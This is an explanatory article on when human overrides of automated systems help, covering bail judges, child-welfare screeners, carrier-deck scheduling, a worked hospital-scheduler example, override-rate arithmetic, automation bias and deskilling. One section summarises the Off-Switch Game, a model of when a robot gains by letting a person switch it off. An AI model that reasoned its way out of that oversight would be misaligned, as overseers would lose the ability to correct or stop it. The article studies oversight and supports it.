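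Overrides by 10% of the judges helped. Those judges overrode the program about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them by ranking its judges by override rate.

The method assesses people on average and can't show whether a particular override was right. Even for individual judges, the estimates were generally too imprecise to be reliable, so the researchers reported only the shares. They also had to assume that the line extends to 100% as expected, although other ways of extending it gave similar results. Few workplaces meet the method's conditions, which include many operators, cases assigned by chance and one agreed objective. If one hospital coordinator handles all the heart operations, there is nobody to compare her with.

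### Simulating both choices

A simulation can replay the same situation with a different decision each time. *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program* (Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) did this for the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, where experienced officers reschedule launches and landings without software when something breaks. The researchers interviewed more than two dozen naval personnel and condensed their practice into nine rules of thumb, such as changing the schedule as little as possible and spreading work evenly across the deck.

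The team then built an optimiser, a program that searches for the schedule with the lowest total task time, giving more weight to urgent aircraft. An operator repaired the schedule after a breakdown, using either the officers' rules or the optimiser. The team ran each of three scenarios 30 times with each method. The officers' rules did better on 11 of 17 measures and the optimiser on three, though most differences were small. The other three measures showed no clear difference.

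In one scenario, an aircraft returning to the ship starts to leak fuel. The officers' rules moved it forward 11 places in the landing order, while the optimiser moved it forward one. The optimiser finished the whole operation in 54.4 minutes instead of 55.5, with no increase in the number of aircraft that ran low on fuel.

Another scenario added two urgent launches while aircraft were landing. The optimiser changed the position of almost every aircraft in the landing order. Each change added a little time that its model did not include, and the operation took 47.2 minutes. Under the officers' rules, the leaking aircraft moved to the front, those ahead of it moved back one place, and the operation took 45.9 minutes.

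An officer who overrode the optimiser in the first of these scenarios would have lost about a minute and gained a safety margin. Whether that was worthwhile depends on rare accidents, and 30 runs provide very little evidence about those. An accident with a one in 1,000 chance of happening in each run would have about a 3% chance of occurring at all in 30 runs. The simulation was also uncertain because there was no published data on deck operations, so the team estimated timings from interviews, videos and visits. Naval staff thought the simulation was realistic, but nobody formally validated it.

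When a system's rules are incomplete, simulation has a more basic weakness: the people who build it may leave out the same facts. If the hospital's simulation also treated the shared device as two devices, both simulated operations would go ahead on time, and the coordinator's override would seem to have wasted two and a half hours.

### What separates good overrides from bad

The hotline workers in Allegheny County generally helped, while most of the bail judges did harm. One likely reason is that the workers had more information that the program lacked. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information when the program's queries returned zeros. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that this information and experience helped the workers notice when a score was wrong.

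The bail judges had less information to add. They generally decided before the hearing, using a report that listed everything the program had used plus some further details, such as a description of the charges. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions.

Angelova and colleagues devised a way to test whether a judge's extra information was useful. They trained a new program to predict the judges' decisions using only the facts that the original program used. This produced an imitation of the judges without their private information. The good judges did better than their imitation, so they were probably making good use of that information. The bad judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that whatever they added was mostly noise.

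Some of the noise had identifiable causes. The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall. In a survey, they attached far more importance than the successful judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

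Habit can also produce bad overrides, because people may keep taking a precaution after the reason for it is gone. The carrier officers' large safety margins may be an example, since the optimiser used smaller ones in the simulation without visible loss of safety. But the simulation was too limited to show that the officers should change their practice.

Some overrides look bad only because the measure leaves out what the operator was trying to achieve. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on shops where managers changed the computer's stock orders to account for handling costs, which the program ignored. In Allegheny County, using the program alone at the same overall investigation rate would have led to investigations in 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. With workers deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%. Measuring only how well the workers predicted risk would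 not show that they had narrowed this gap.

The hospital can apply these findings to the reasons in its log. "Theatre 3 needs the shared device until 11.00" gives a fact that the software lacked and that someone can check. "Better this way" might be based on equally good knowledge or on habit, and a reviewer can't tell which.

### The off-switch game

Even a person who often makes mistakes may be worth having as a safeguard. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses when this is true, using a mathematical model of a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot is unsure whether an action would benefit the person. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

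Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, with being switched off counted as zero. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is E[*U*], the average of *U*. If it waits and the person always decides correctly, only the good actions go ahead, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than E[*U*] or zero. A robot whose objective is the person's benefit therefore never does worse on average by waiting for someone infallible, and it does better whenever the action might turn out either well or badly.

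When the person is fallible, the result depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often the person makes mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is good and −40 if it is bad. The person stops 70% of bad actions but also 20% of good ones. The table shows the expected value for a robot that estimates a 10% chance that the action is bad, and for one that estimates a 2% chance.

| | 10% chance that the action is bad | 2% chance that the action is bad |
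|---|---|---|
| Robot acts immediately | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Infallible person can stop it | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Fallible person can stop it | 6.0 | 7.6 |

The more uncertain robot does better by letting the fallible person decide, because stopping a few very bad actions is worth losing some good ones. The more confident robot does better by acting immediately, because the person would have few bad actions to stop but would still block a fifth of the good ones.

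This reasoning depends on the robot estimating its own uncertainty accurately. A system with incomplete rules may be confident because of what its rules leave out. The hospital's scheduler has no information that the device is shared, so it calculates that a double booking carries no risk. If the scheduler could decide when to accept an override, it would have no basis for accepting this one. The people who decide whether operators can override a system therefore need an estimate of its error rate that doesn't come from the system.

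### When the power to override pays

The same calculation works for any system whose error rate someone has measured. Let *B* be the average benefit of a needed override, compared with letting the wrong decision stand, and *C* the average cost of a needless one. Operators make needed overrides in a share *p* × *h* of all decisions, and needless ones in a share (1 − *p*) × *f*. The power to override is worth having if

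*p* × *h* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*.

In the hospital, *p* is 4%, *h* is 70% and *f* is 2%. The left side is 0.028*B* and the right side is 0.0192*C*, so allowing overrides does more good than harm as long as *C* is less than about 1.46 times *B*. Equivalently, the 280 useful overrides outweigh the 192 needless ones unless each needless one does at least about 1.46 times as much harm as a useful one prevents.

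If a needed override prevents an average of one hour's delay and a needless one wastes ten minutes, the coordinators save 280 hours a quarter and waste 32. The balance would be much worse if needless overrides often moved patients away from equipment they needed. The formula leaves out the cost of staffing the desk for 780 hours, which the hospital would have to subtract from the benefit if it employed people only to staff the desk.

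Better software makes the condition harder to meet, because coordinators have fewer errors to catch but about as many correct assignments to change needlessly. Suppose *B* and *C* are equal, and coordinators continue to catch 70% of errors and needlessly change 2% of correct assignments. The power to override then does more harm than good once the error rate falls below about 2.8%. At that point, the hospital could try to reduce needless overrides before it considers removing the power.

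Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Preventing a single fatal error may be worth more than all the other overrides in a quarter, and a hospital that has not yet had such an error will set *B* too low. The balance may differ between types of decision, as it did for the retailer's growing and declining products. It therefore makes sense to apply the condition separately to high-risk operations, where *B* is likely to be largest, and to routine ones.

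Suppose reviewers examine all 472 of the hospital's overrides and correctly identify the 280 that changed a wrong assignment. They can report that 59% of overrides were right. This figure is useful for deciding whether coordinators interfere too much, but it doesn't measure how many wrong assignments they left unchanged.

The other case that fits the same log, with an 8% error rate and a 36% catch rate, would look slightly better. Reviewers would find that 288 of the 472 overrides (61%) were right, and *C* could rise to about 1.57 times *B* before overrides did more harm than good. But coordinators would be missing more than four times as many errors, and only a check of unchanged assignments could reveal this.

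## What a falling override rate can mean

Suppose that a year later the hospital's scheduler still makes 10,000 assignments a quarter, but coordinators change only 268 of them instead of 472. The override rate has fallen from 4.72% to 2.68%. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop of 204 overrides, because the difference between two such quarters has a standard error of only about 27 if overrides occur independently of one another. The hospital's managers want to know whether patients are safer.

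### One number and three unknowns

The override rate *r* is again the sum of a useful and a needless part, which depend on the error rate *p*, the catch rate *h* and the needless-override rate *f*:

*r* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Safety depends more on the missed-error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong and that operators let stand:

missed-error rate = *p* × (1 − *h*).

The log supplies only *r*, which is compatible with many different missed-error rates.

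Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests that are sometimes wrong. In their version, *p* is the share of people who have the disease, *h* is the share of ill people who test positive, and *f* is the share of healthy people who test positive. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that this equation has three unknowns and only one piece of information to estimate them from. They cite a review of 69 studies of disease prevalence. None used an error-free test, yet none estimated the true prevalence or reported its test's accuracy.

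If the hospital knew *h* and *f*, it could work backwards to the error rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula, which in this notation is

*p* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*).

With *r* at 2.68%, *h* at 70% and *f* at 2%, the error rate is 1%, but this estimate is very sensitive to *f*. If *f* were 1.5%, the error rate would be 1.7%, and if *f* were 2.5%, it would be less than 0.3%. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating the test's false positive rate from only 32 uninfected people.

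The observed rate excludes some combinations of *h* and *f*, because *r* is a weighted average of the two and must lie between them. If coordinators override wrong assignments more often than correct ones, a rate of 2.68% means that *f* is at most 2.68% and *h* is at least 2.68%. This is a useful limit on *f*, but the catch rate *h* could still have almost any value.

When *h* and *f* are equal, *r* does not depend on the error rate. Real operators usually override errors more often than correct outputs, but *r* can still respond weakly to errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos and flagged 44% of the errors that researchers had planted, along with 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, cutting the AI's error rate from 4% to 1% would lower the share of flagged outputs only from 11.4% to 10.3%. The share would fall by nearly as much if the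 error rate stayed at 4% and the experts flagged 9% of correct outputs instead of 10%.

### Better software or less attentive operators

The table compares the hospital's starting quarter with three possible explanations for the fall.

| | Starting quarter | Better software | Disengaged operators | No needless overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*p*) | 4% | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate (*h*) | 70% | 70% | 25% | 70% |
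| Needless-override rate (*f*) | 2% | 2% | 1.75% | 0% |
| Useful overrides | 280 | 70 | 100 | 280 |
| Needless overrides | 192 | 198 | 168 | 0 |
| Override rate | 4.72% | 2.68% | 2.68% | 2.80% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 59% | 26% | 37% | 100% |
| Missed errors | 120 | 30 | 300 | 120 |

The override rate could have fallen to 2.68% because the software improved while the coordinators worked as before, in which case missed errors fell from 120 to 30, or because the software stayed the same and the coordinators stopped checking properly, in which case missed errors rose to 300. If coordinators had merely stopped making needless changes, the rate would be almost as low, at 2.8%. Patients would be spared some pointless moves, but the coordinators would still miss 120 errors.

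People sometimes catch as few as a quarter of a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% of the mammograms correctly, and the most experienced 46%. The system was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 test images, so these figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

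A catch rate can also look much too high if it covers only the cases where people disagreed with the software. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of people making decisions with AI advice, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. When a person's own first judgement differed from the AI's, they rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but they also rejected correct advice 66% of the time.

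But the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and people disagreed with its wrong advice in only 13% of cases. In the other 10%, they had already made the same mistake themselves. If they kept those answers, they caught about 45% of the AI's errors overall, compared with 80% of the errors they had disagreed with.

### Why reviewing the overrides does not settle it

The managers might ask experts to review all 268 overrides. The experts would find that 26% were right if the software had improved, and 37% if the coordinators had disengaged. A manager who took a higher share of right overrides as a good sign would therefore choose the wrong explanation.

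The share is low in the safe case because there are few errors left to catch, while coordinators still change 2% of a slightly larger number of correct assignments. Doctors and vets have the same problem when they test for something rare. Lewis and Torgerson describe a herd of 118 cattle in a part of England where bovine tuberculosis is uncommon. One animal had tested positive on a skin test, so they estimated that about 1% of the herd was infected. A follow-up blood test detects 91% of infected animals and wrongly flags only 3.5% of healthy ones, but another animal that tested positive on the blood test would still have only a 20% chance of being infected.

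The share also depends on who is on duty. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) gave 13 doctors the same 100 images and the same AI predictions, 95% of which were correct for the main diagnosis. When doctors first disagreed with the AI and then rejected its advice, their final diagnosis was correct in 33 of 104 cases (32%). Junior residents were correct in 8 of 48 such cases (17%) and senior residents in 14 of 30 (47%). The groups are small, but a hospital that changed its mix of junior and senior staff could see the share change even if its software stayed the same.

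A very high share of right overrides would not prove that all was well either. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. In the usual model of such a task, a coordinator overrides an assignment once her suspicion passes a threshold. Coordinators who raise that threshold, perhaps because they dislike overruling the software, make fewer overrides, both right and wrong.

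Suppose coordinators can still tell wrong assignments from correct ones as well as they could in the starting quarter, but raise their threshold for overriding until they catch only 25% of errors. If their suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for wrong and correct assignments, they would make 100 useful overrides and only about six needless ones. Reviewers would judge about 95% of the overrides right, even though coordinators missed 300 errors. In the table's version of disengagement, *f* hardly falls, because the coordinators have become worse at telling wrong assignments from correct ones.

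All these reviews leave out the 9,732 assignments that nobody changed. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seems to recognise this gap. The ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, but also expects them to plan tests on samples of decisions. It also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

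### Repairing the errors that operators already catch

So far the catch rate has been a single number, but some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose 300 of the hospital's 400 errors are easy to see, such as a four-hour operation booked into a two-hour slot, and coordinators catch 90% of them. The other 100 are hard to see, such as two theatres needing the same device when neither booking mentions it, and coordinators catch 10%. In total, they catch 270 + 10 = 280 errors and miss 30 + 90 = 120, as before.

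The engineers who maintain the software read the override log and fix the errors that appear most often. Of the 280 useful overrides in the log, 270 concern easy errors. The engineers eliminate 90% of the easy errors and none of the hard ones.

| | Before | After fixing easy errors | After fixing hard errors instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors: caught / missed | 270 / 30 | 27 / 3 | 270 / 30 |
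| Hard errors: caught / missed | 10 / 90 | 10 / 90 | 1 / 9 |
| Useful overrides | 280 | 37 | 271 |
| Missed errors | 120 | 93 | 39 |
| Override rate, with *f* at 2% | 4.72% | 2.34% | 4.65% |

Useful overrides fall by 87% but missed errors by only 22%. The software's error rate has dropped from 4% to 1.3%, but mostly because it makes fewer of the errors that coordinators were already correcting. The overall catch rate also drops, from 70% to 28%, although every coordinator is as attentive as before. Someone who measured this fall might wrongly accuse them of carelessness.

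In the last column, the engineers make the opposite choice and eliminate nine-tenths of the hard errors. This would cut missed errors by two-thirds but barely change the override rate, so a manager who judged the engineers by that rate would think they had achieved almost nothing.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows the same limit in a simulation of checks on America's food assistance programme. An AI flags payments for people to correct, but it cannot detect some types of error. When it finds every error of the types it can detect, reviewing only the payments it flags lets 21 jurisdictions reach their target. Combining this with ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI did not flag, raises the number to 27.

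The reduction in risk also depends on how much harm each error causes. If the 30 missed easy errors each caused a short delay and the hard ones sometimes left a surgeon without equipment, fixing the easy ones would reduce residual risk by less than 22%. If a missed easy error could be fatal, the engineers' choice might have been right.

### Changes in the mix of cases

The overall override rate can fall even if the rate for every type of case rises. Suppose 4,000 of the original assignments were for operations that needed special equipment, and a year later another hospital has taken over most of these operations.

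| | Starting quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Standard operations | 72 of 6,000 (1.2%) | 148 of 9,000 (1.6%) |
| Operations needing special equipment | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| All operations | 472 of 10,000 (4.72%) | 268 of 10,000 (2.68%) |

Coordinators now change a larger share of each type, but most of the work is of the type they seldom change. To remove the effect of the mix, the hospital can apply the new override rates to the old case numbers. That gives about 99 overrides among 6,000 standard operations and 480 among 4,000 special ones, or 5.8% overall, up from 4.7%.

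This adjustment works only if the categories keep the same meaning. Suppose the hospital reclassifies 1,000 of the original special operations as standard because their equipment has become common, and coordinators had changed 50 of those 1,000. The rate for special operations rises from 10% to 11.7% (350 of the remaining 3,000), and the rate for standard operations rises from 1.2% to 1.7%, even though coordinators handled every case as before and the total is still 472 changes.

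A new mix can also change how often the software is wrong. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a program that searches medical notes for certain side effects of treatment. The program performed worse in live use than on a curated set of older notes. The researchers think this was probably due in part to a wider range of cases, new record templates and different note-writing habits. Coordinators may also be better at catching errors in some types of operation than in others. To estimate its error rate from its override rate, the hospital therefore needs separate values of *h* and *f* for each type of operation, as Edwards and colleagues explain for medical tests.

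### Stricter rules, longer queues and new definitions

A company can also lower the override rate directly by making overrides harder. In 2026, Business Insider reported that managers at some Amazon warehouses kept overruling software that recommends where staff should work. El HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'*, a summary of that report, says managers complained that the software withdrew workers after brief dips in parcel volume and ignored differences in workers' abilities. An internal document set a goal of much stricter enforcement for 2026. Amazon replied that it was testing the technology at a few American sites, where managers still made the final staffing decisions.

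If the hospital added an approval step that deterred half of all overrides, both useful and needless, the rate would fall to 2.36% and missed errors would rise from 120 to 260. Staff might also override the system in ways the log doesn't record. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* mentions "loopholes" that managers used to add staff hours, and a hospital coordinator might similarly mark theatres as closed.

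Overload can have a similar effect without any new rule. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that handles some tasks automatically and passes riskier ones to a team of limited size. Each task sent to the team delays those behind it, so the model's best policy sends fewer tasks to people as the queue grows. Interventions could then fall in the busiest weeks even if the software was no better and the staff were just as careful. The best policy also sends more tasks to people when the software becomes less reliable, so the two effects may partly cancel out. The model is theoretical, but a hospital that lets coordinators skip low-risk assignments when they are busy would follow a similar rule.

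An override rate can fall sharply when the definition of an override changes. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025), a language model produced diagnoses from 6,689 old patient records, a formula scored each diagnosis, and the researchers counted an override whenever the score was below a threshold. The score depended partly on how closely the diagnosis matched the one already in the record, which a doctor seeing a new patient would not have. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds and other settings, the reported override rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29%. The paper suggests that such methods can make clinicians more willing to accept AI diagnoses, but no clinicians took part in the study.

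### When the rate rises

A rising override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the hospital retrains its disengaged coordinators and their catch rate returns from 25% to 70%, with *p* still at 4% and *f* at 1.75%. The override rate rises from 2.68% to 4.48% and missed errors fall from 300 to 120, but managers who had set a target of fewer overrides would record this as a failure.

A rise can also mean that the software has got worse. If the error rate in the starting quarter doubled to 8%, with *h* and *f* unchanged, the override rate would rise from 4.72% to 7.44%. Coordinators would catch twice as many errors, but the number they missed would also double, from 120 to 240.

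The same rise to 7.44% could come entirely from needless overrides, if *f* went up from 2% to about 4.8%. Coordinators would then make 272 more needless changes a quarter and catch no more errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment where the overseers were language models. When the models saw a record of the procedure behind a piece of work, they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work, but their detection of errors did not change. The evidence against the faulty work was always on screen, so the models were already catching nearly all the errors and had little room to improve. People looking for less obvious errors might respond differently.

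### Patterns that point towards a cause

The dates, names and reasons in the log can make one explanation more likely than another. If a new software version caused the fall, the override rate should drop for every coordinator on the day the hospital installs it. The drop should also be largest for the faults that the version was meant to fix. For example, if version 5.3 records that theatres 3 and 4 share a device, overrides logged for that reason should almost disappear, while those for other reasons continue.

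But a release often changes more than the rules. The new version may also have a screen that hides the equipment list, so from that day coordinators would miss errors they used to catch. A new approval procedure might start the same day. If the engineers fixed mainly easy errors, the log would show a convincing drop in overrides where one was expected, even though most of the missed errors remained.

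If coordinators are gradually losing interest, each person's override rate should fall with time in the job, whichever version is running. A coordinator who joins this month should override more than a colleague with two years in the job who handles the same kind of case. Learning produces the same pattern, because new coordinators may change many correct assignments until they understand the software's choices. In that case, *f* is falling and *h* may be steady or even rising. A slow decline that affects everyone equally, including new staff, might instead come from a steady clean-up of the hospital's equipment records.

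Comparing busy days with quiet ones can help identify overload. If coordinators override 2% of assignments on the busiest days and 5% on the quietest, they may lack time to check. But the hospital may also schedule more routine operations on busy days, so the comparison should be between similar cases. Dividing the data this finely leaves very few overrides in each group. If coordinators override 60 assignments for high-risk operations in one quarter, a count of 45 or 75 in a later quarter could easily be due to chance.

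Evidence from outside the log is more persuasive, especially when it comes from a randomised comparison. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* found that workers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from an algorithm's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some workers had information that the algorithm lacked, but others had no better solution. The researchers built a new algorithm that accounted for the workers' likely changes, and randomly assigned orders to the new version or the old one.

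Among the packages the new version targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%, according to *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021). Random assignment makes a change in staff, season or type of order an unlikely explanation. The shorter packing time is evidence that the new instructions were better, since workers who had stopped correcting bad ones would probably not have packed faster. A hospital could compare two versions of its scheduler in the same way and measure delays and cancelled operations, but such a trial, like the flight deck simulation, would reveal little about rare, serious errors.

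## Why operators stop intervening

When neither the software nor the mix of cases explains a fall in overrides, the cause is probably the operators or their employer. Operators may stop noticing errors, defer to a system that is failing, or lose the skill they need to judge it. Their employer may give them too little time or discourage them from disagreeing with it. Operators may also have learned that the system is right more often than they used to think, in which case the lower override rate is an improvement.

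### Attention during long runs of correct output

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Process plants often tried to keep operators alert by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

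In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied the problem in a flight simulation. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in four 30-minute sessions while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. They had to notice when the routine missed one. For some, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

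After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures. Some of these routines were consistently poor, so the quality of the automation can't fully explain the result. People seem to check a routine less when it behaves consistently, even if it doesn't perform especially well.

When monitoring was the only task, people were very good at noticing failures, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This suggests that they missed failures in the main experiment partly because the other tasks competed for their attention. The sessions lasted only half an hour, while a real plant may run for months without a fault, so this result doesn't contradict the research Bainbridge cited.

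A hospital coordinator who checks assignments between phone calls is in a similar position to the people with several tasks. If her attention fades, the log should show fewer overrides as each session goes on and more again after a break. The same pattern would appear if the software listed the hardest cases first, so the hospital should compare similar cases she checked early and late in a session.

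### Rare errors are easier to miss

An attentive operator may still miss errors because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using tasks in which people look for a target in a picture. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the proportion of targets people missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

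People are also more likely to miss a type of target that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A coordinator might therefore be good at spotting operations that are too long for their slots but still miss a double-booked device if double bookings happen only twice a year.

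Experience doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice hazards that have become rare. The effect is also hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

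People may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do so before they have finished looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested another explanation, that their minds wander. They had people search for a letter T among letter Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

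The final data covered 60 people, who missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Several analyses suggested that minds wandered more often in the group with rare targets, but the analyses of searches without a target showed no clear difference between the groups. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target frequency usually added little to their predictions of who would miss a target. They did not conclude that mind wandering explains everything, because the models that left out frequency often performed only slightly better than those that included it. They also could not randomly assign when people's minds wandered, so something else that varied between moments, such as tiredness, might cause both the wandering and the misses.

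When errors become rarer, operators tend to miss a larger share of them, which reduces the benefit of better software. Suppose the hospital's software improves until only 1% of its assignments are wrong, and coordinators then miss 60% of the errors instead of 30%. They miss 60 errors a quarter, which is twice as many as they would have missed at their old catch rate but half the original 120. Even if coordinators caught nothing, fewer errors would reach patients than before, because the software would make only 100. Whenever the new error rate is lower than the old missed-error rate (1.2% in the hospital), fewer errors get through, however few the operators catch. This comparison doesn't account for how serious the errors are.

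The override log would hardly show the lower catch rate. With *f* still at 2%, coordinators would make 238 overrides instead of the 268 expected from better software alone, and chance could easily explain a difference of 30. The time they spend on each assignment is also hard to interpret. People who answer too soon should be faster than before, but Dewis and colleagues found that people whose minds had wandered took longer over searches with no target. A long pause before a coordinator accepts an assignment may therefore mean that she was checking it carefully or that her mind had wandered.

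### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

Sometimes an operator examines the evidence and still defers to the system, which is one form of automation bias. The operator uses the output as a shortcut instead of searching for information, or anchors on it and looks mainly for evidence that agrees with it. A sensible operator would become more sceptical as the system gets worse.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. They recruited 48 people in Germany: 11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with a visual display, and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been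 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound and the picture also came from different recordings, as a further sign of malfunction.

Participants classified 81% of the first block correctly. They would have scored 90% by accepting all of the AI's advice, so they were overriding a reliable system too often. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many participants caught its one mistake.

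By the last block, participants were accepting too many answers from an AI that was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override. Participants were correct 58% of the time and so caught 58% of the AI's errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing at random.

Participants' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in their own answers fell by about the same amount. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change.

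The experiment also tested a common remedy, which is to have people form their own view first. Half the participants classified each recording and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The others saw the advice first. The researchers expected the first group to catch more errors, but it did no better overall. In the last block it scored 52%, compared with 65% for the second group.

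That gap is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, it is only about 1.7 times its standard error and could be due to chance. But the expected benefit did not appear either. The first group's unaided answers stayed about equally accurate, while their confidence in those answers fell. In the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their unaided ones because some people abandoned sound opinions.

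The test was artificial. The AI deteriorated within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and doctors had no patient to examine. Because the sound and picture in the last block didn't match, we can't tell how much of that result came from the bad advice. A gradual or intermittent fault might be harder to notice, but a doctor who could see the patient's other test results might have more reason to question the AI.

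A record of the answers would still have shown a change that few participants noticed. At most 29% of their answers differed from the AI's in the first block, compared with 58% in the last, so disagreement at least doubled. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers, who can watch many cases at once, should share the job of detecting malfunctions. If the hospital in our example stored coordinators' first choices as well as their final ones, it could also count how often they abandoned a correct answer. A rise in that number would be a clearer sign of misplaced trust than a fall in overrides, which might have many other causes.

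### Skills that operators no longer use

An operator needs to know what a good decision looks like to catch a bad one. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that maintains this knowledge. An experienced plant operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below its target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may become inexperienced again. He will then probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

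Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge described a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. In the hospital, the coordinators who once drew up the whole schedule by hand might keep catching errors for years, and the catch rate might fall only when they retire.

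The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

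The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

However, patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was at least 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. Zhou (2025), in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought the patients probably still differed in other ways. She also objected that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera.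 Doctors search most carefully during withdrawal, and the time they take can strongly affect how much they find.

The doctors may also have been busier. Leaving aside the first 100 examinations at each centre, the study counted 1,382 examinations, with and without AI, after AI was introduced, compared with 795 in a period of roughly the same length before. If that reflects a real increase in workload, tiredness or haste could explain some of the fall.

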